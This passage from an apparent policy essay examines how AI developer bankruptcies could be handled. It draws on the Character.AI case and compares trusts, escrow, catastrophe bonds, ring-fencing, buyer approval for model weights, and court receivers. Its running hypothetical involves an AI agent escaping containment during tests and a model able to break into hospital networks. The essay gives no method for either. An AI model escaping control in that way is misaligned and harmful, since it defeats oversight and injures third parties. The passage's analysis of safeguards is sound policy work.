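The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, but several other groups are paid before families with claims. Lenders with collateral are paid first, up to the collateral's value. The costs of the bankruptcy follow, including lawyers, bankers and anyone who supplies the company after it files, and then certain wages and taxes. People the company injured before it filed generally rank with its other unsecured creditors, such as unpaid suppliers, and receive the same fraction of what they are owed. In a liquidation, fines that don't compensate anyone rank below these claims.

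Character.AI could lose more than $20 million during the case if it kept losing $8 million a month until it closed the sales on December 31. Its payroll has probably shrunk, though, since most of the staff left. Insurance might pay some of the families, and the company has reached preliminary settlements with five of them.

Personal liability becomes more valuable at this point. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company, but not normally those against its founders. The Kentucky Attorney General had sued both founders alongside the company in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* States can also keep enforcing their safety laws against a bankrupt company, though they have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. Realtid reports that Disney and the former employees had negotiated releases from liability, but the judge did not approve them with the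 auction rules. He can consider them later. In its 2024 *Purdue Pharma* decision, the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release people who are not themselves bankrupt from victims' claims unless the victims consent.

Selling private chats is dangerous because the buyer can read them. If the example developer's model can break into hospital networks, selling its weights is also dangerous, because the buyer and anyone who steals the buyer's copy can run the model. A responsible judge may therefore refuse to let a creditor seize the weights. The developer's managers will know this, which weakens the creditor's threat to seize them.

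### Money set apart in advance

American nuclear regulators generally require a power company to build up a decommissioning fund outside its control, usually in a trust, or to provide another form of security. This way, they do not rely on what the company will own when a reactor closes. Creditors normally cannot take money from the fund to satisfy the company's other debts.

Decommissioning funds pay to make a closed reactor safe and do not compensate accident victims. An AI fund could have the same limited purpose. For instance, the example developer could be required to keep $300 million in a trust to guard its weights and pay a small staff for a year after it failed. The developer could afford this, and the trust would give a court time to decide what to do with the model. The trust would not cover the victims' $20 billion.

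Coal mining shows why the money has to be separate. Several American states let large coal companies guarantee mine cleanup with an unsecured promise, called a self-bond. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy had more than $2 billion of self-bonds outstanding when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, just when the states needed a more reliable guarantee.

Escrow is simpler. Before the developer runs a high-risk test, the parent could deposit $1 billion with a neutral third party, who would pay victims if the AI agent escaped and return the money if it didn't. Victims could collect without finding or selling any of the developer's assets. But $1 billion would cover only 5% of a $20 billion loss. The deposit is also a weak incentive, since reducing the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% would save the parent an expected $10 million on it.

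A catastrophe bond can bring in money from outside the group. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sponsor bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the company releases the money to cover the losses, and the investors lose some or all of what they put in.

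The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money each year and want that back, plus four to six times as much for taking the risk. The developer would then pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover about $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, that could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

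At those rates, $10 billion of cover would cost the example developer $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. The guarded network from the earlier example would halve the risk, which would cut that cost by $500 million to $700 million if investors noticed and kept the same multiple. The whole group would also save $600 million on its own potential losses, bringing the benefit to at most $1.3 billion. The network costs $1.5 billion, so the group still wouldn't build it. Covering the full $200 billion would cost at least $20 billion a year, and investors held only about $60 billion in catastrophe bonds of every kind at the end of 2025.

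A catastrophe bond's definition of a catastrophe matters as much as its price. Jamaica received a full $150 million payout soon after Hurricane Melissa in 2025 because the payout depended on measurements of the storm. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had more complicated conditions and did not pay for COVID-19 until spring 2020, when the disease had spread around the world. An AI bond that pays only after a court assigns blame could take years to pay. One that pays when an agent enters an outside network would be faster, but someone must detect the intrusion and trace it to the right model. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

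The bond should also pay directly into a trust for the victims. If it paid the developer after a bankruptcy, lenders and suppliers might claim a share of the money.

### Ring-fencing the developer

Since 2019, the largest British banks have had to keep household deposits in a company separate from their investment banking. That company must have its own capital, deal with the rest of the group on the terms it would offer an unrelated company, and be able to keep running if another part of the group fails.

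Separate capital makes a rescue easier. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Bank of England sold its British subsidiary to HSBC over a weekend for £1. The subsidiary was too small for the ring-fencing rules, but it had its own balance sheet and license, so HSBC could take it over without also buying its American parent.

Under a similar rule, the example developer would own enough chips to run its safety systems, employ its own containment staff, and have a computing contract that its parent couldn't cancel without a regulator's consent. This would protect the developer's board from retaliation and let a court deal with the developer separately from its parent if the developer failed.

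But British ring-fencing protects depositors from dangers elsewhere in the group, whereas the danger in the example comes from inside the developer. Ring-fencing would not help victims reach the parent's $55 billion. It would not contain the model either, because someone can copy the weights to a sister company much faster than a bank can move deposits.

### Selling only to approved buyers

The owner of an American nuclear plant cannot transfer its operating license without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent, even in bankruptcy. Lenders that take a plant as collateral account for this restriction when they lend. A legislature could likewise require a regulator's consent for any transfer of a dangerous model's weights, so that they could go only to a buyer whose security and finances the regulator had checked.

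Bankruptcy courts already hear arguments about whether a buyer is suitable. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it had about 13 million customers and proposed to sell its business to a nonprofit headed by its co-founder, according to the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. Many states had objected to selling genetic data without customers' consent, but the court approved the sale. In Character.AI's case, the attorneys general questioned the buyer's ownership partly because the terms allowed undisclosed foreign investors, according to KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026). They had only weeks to investigate the buyer, which was less than a month old. A regulator that approved buyers in advance would have more time to investigate them.

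If the example developer failed, perhaps three competitors could guard its weights properly. With so few bidders, the price would be low, and the victims would bear the loss. The sale might also give the strongest competitor another dangerous model. If no suitable buyer wanted the weights, someone would need the authority to delete them. The FTC used a similar remedy in 2021, when it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deletion stops the danger from spreading only if no other copy exists, and it leaves no weights to sell to compensate the victims.

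Approving a sale also does not control what the buyer does later. Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a new owner could reverse this (Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). A court can make such restrictions a condition of approving the sale, which would legally require the buyer to keep them.

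### A monitor or receiver instead of seizure

A court can leave dangerous assets where they are and change who controls them. A monitor watches the company and reports to the judge, but the company's managers stay in charge. A receiver takes over from the managers and can run the business, stop part of it or prepare it for sale.

Nursing homes present a similar problem, because creditors cannot simply close a home and sell the building while frail people live there. In 2018, Skyline Healthcare, an American chain, ran short of money to pay its staff and buy food. Courts in Kansas and Nebraska put dozens of its homes under receivers, who kept them open while the states looked for new operators.

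Suppose California won its claim that unsafe testing was a nuisance, this time against the example developer. A monitor could read the test logs and tell the judge if a test began before the expert had finished. If the managers kept breaking the order, a receiver could suspend all high-risk tests and keep the safer products running to earn money for the victims. The weights would stay on guarded computers, and the receiver would not have to value or auction them. The chief executive would lose control of the developer, which might matter more to them than a fine.

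Judges consider appointing a receiver drastic and usually try milder remedies first. By the time they appoint a receiver, an AI agent may have escaped several times. If the developer were only a division of the parent, the judge would also have to decide which staff, chips and bank accounts the receiver controlled.

A receiver also needs money. The $300 million trust could pay for guards and a small staff, but not for the computing that a large AI business uses. The parent could still cut off access to the chips unless the order also covered the parent.

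The staff are harder to keep than the chips. No court can force engineers to work for a receiver, and competitors would probably offer them jobs within days. Character.AI kept its platform running during its bankruptcy partly because Disney agreed to lend back people it had just hired from the company. A receiver could offer the example developer's containment engineers bonuses to stay, but unless the trust paid for the bonuses, less would be left for the victims.
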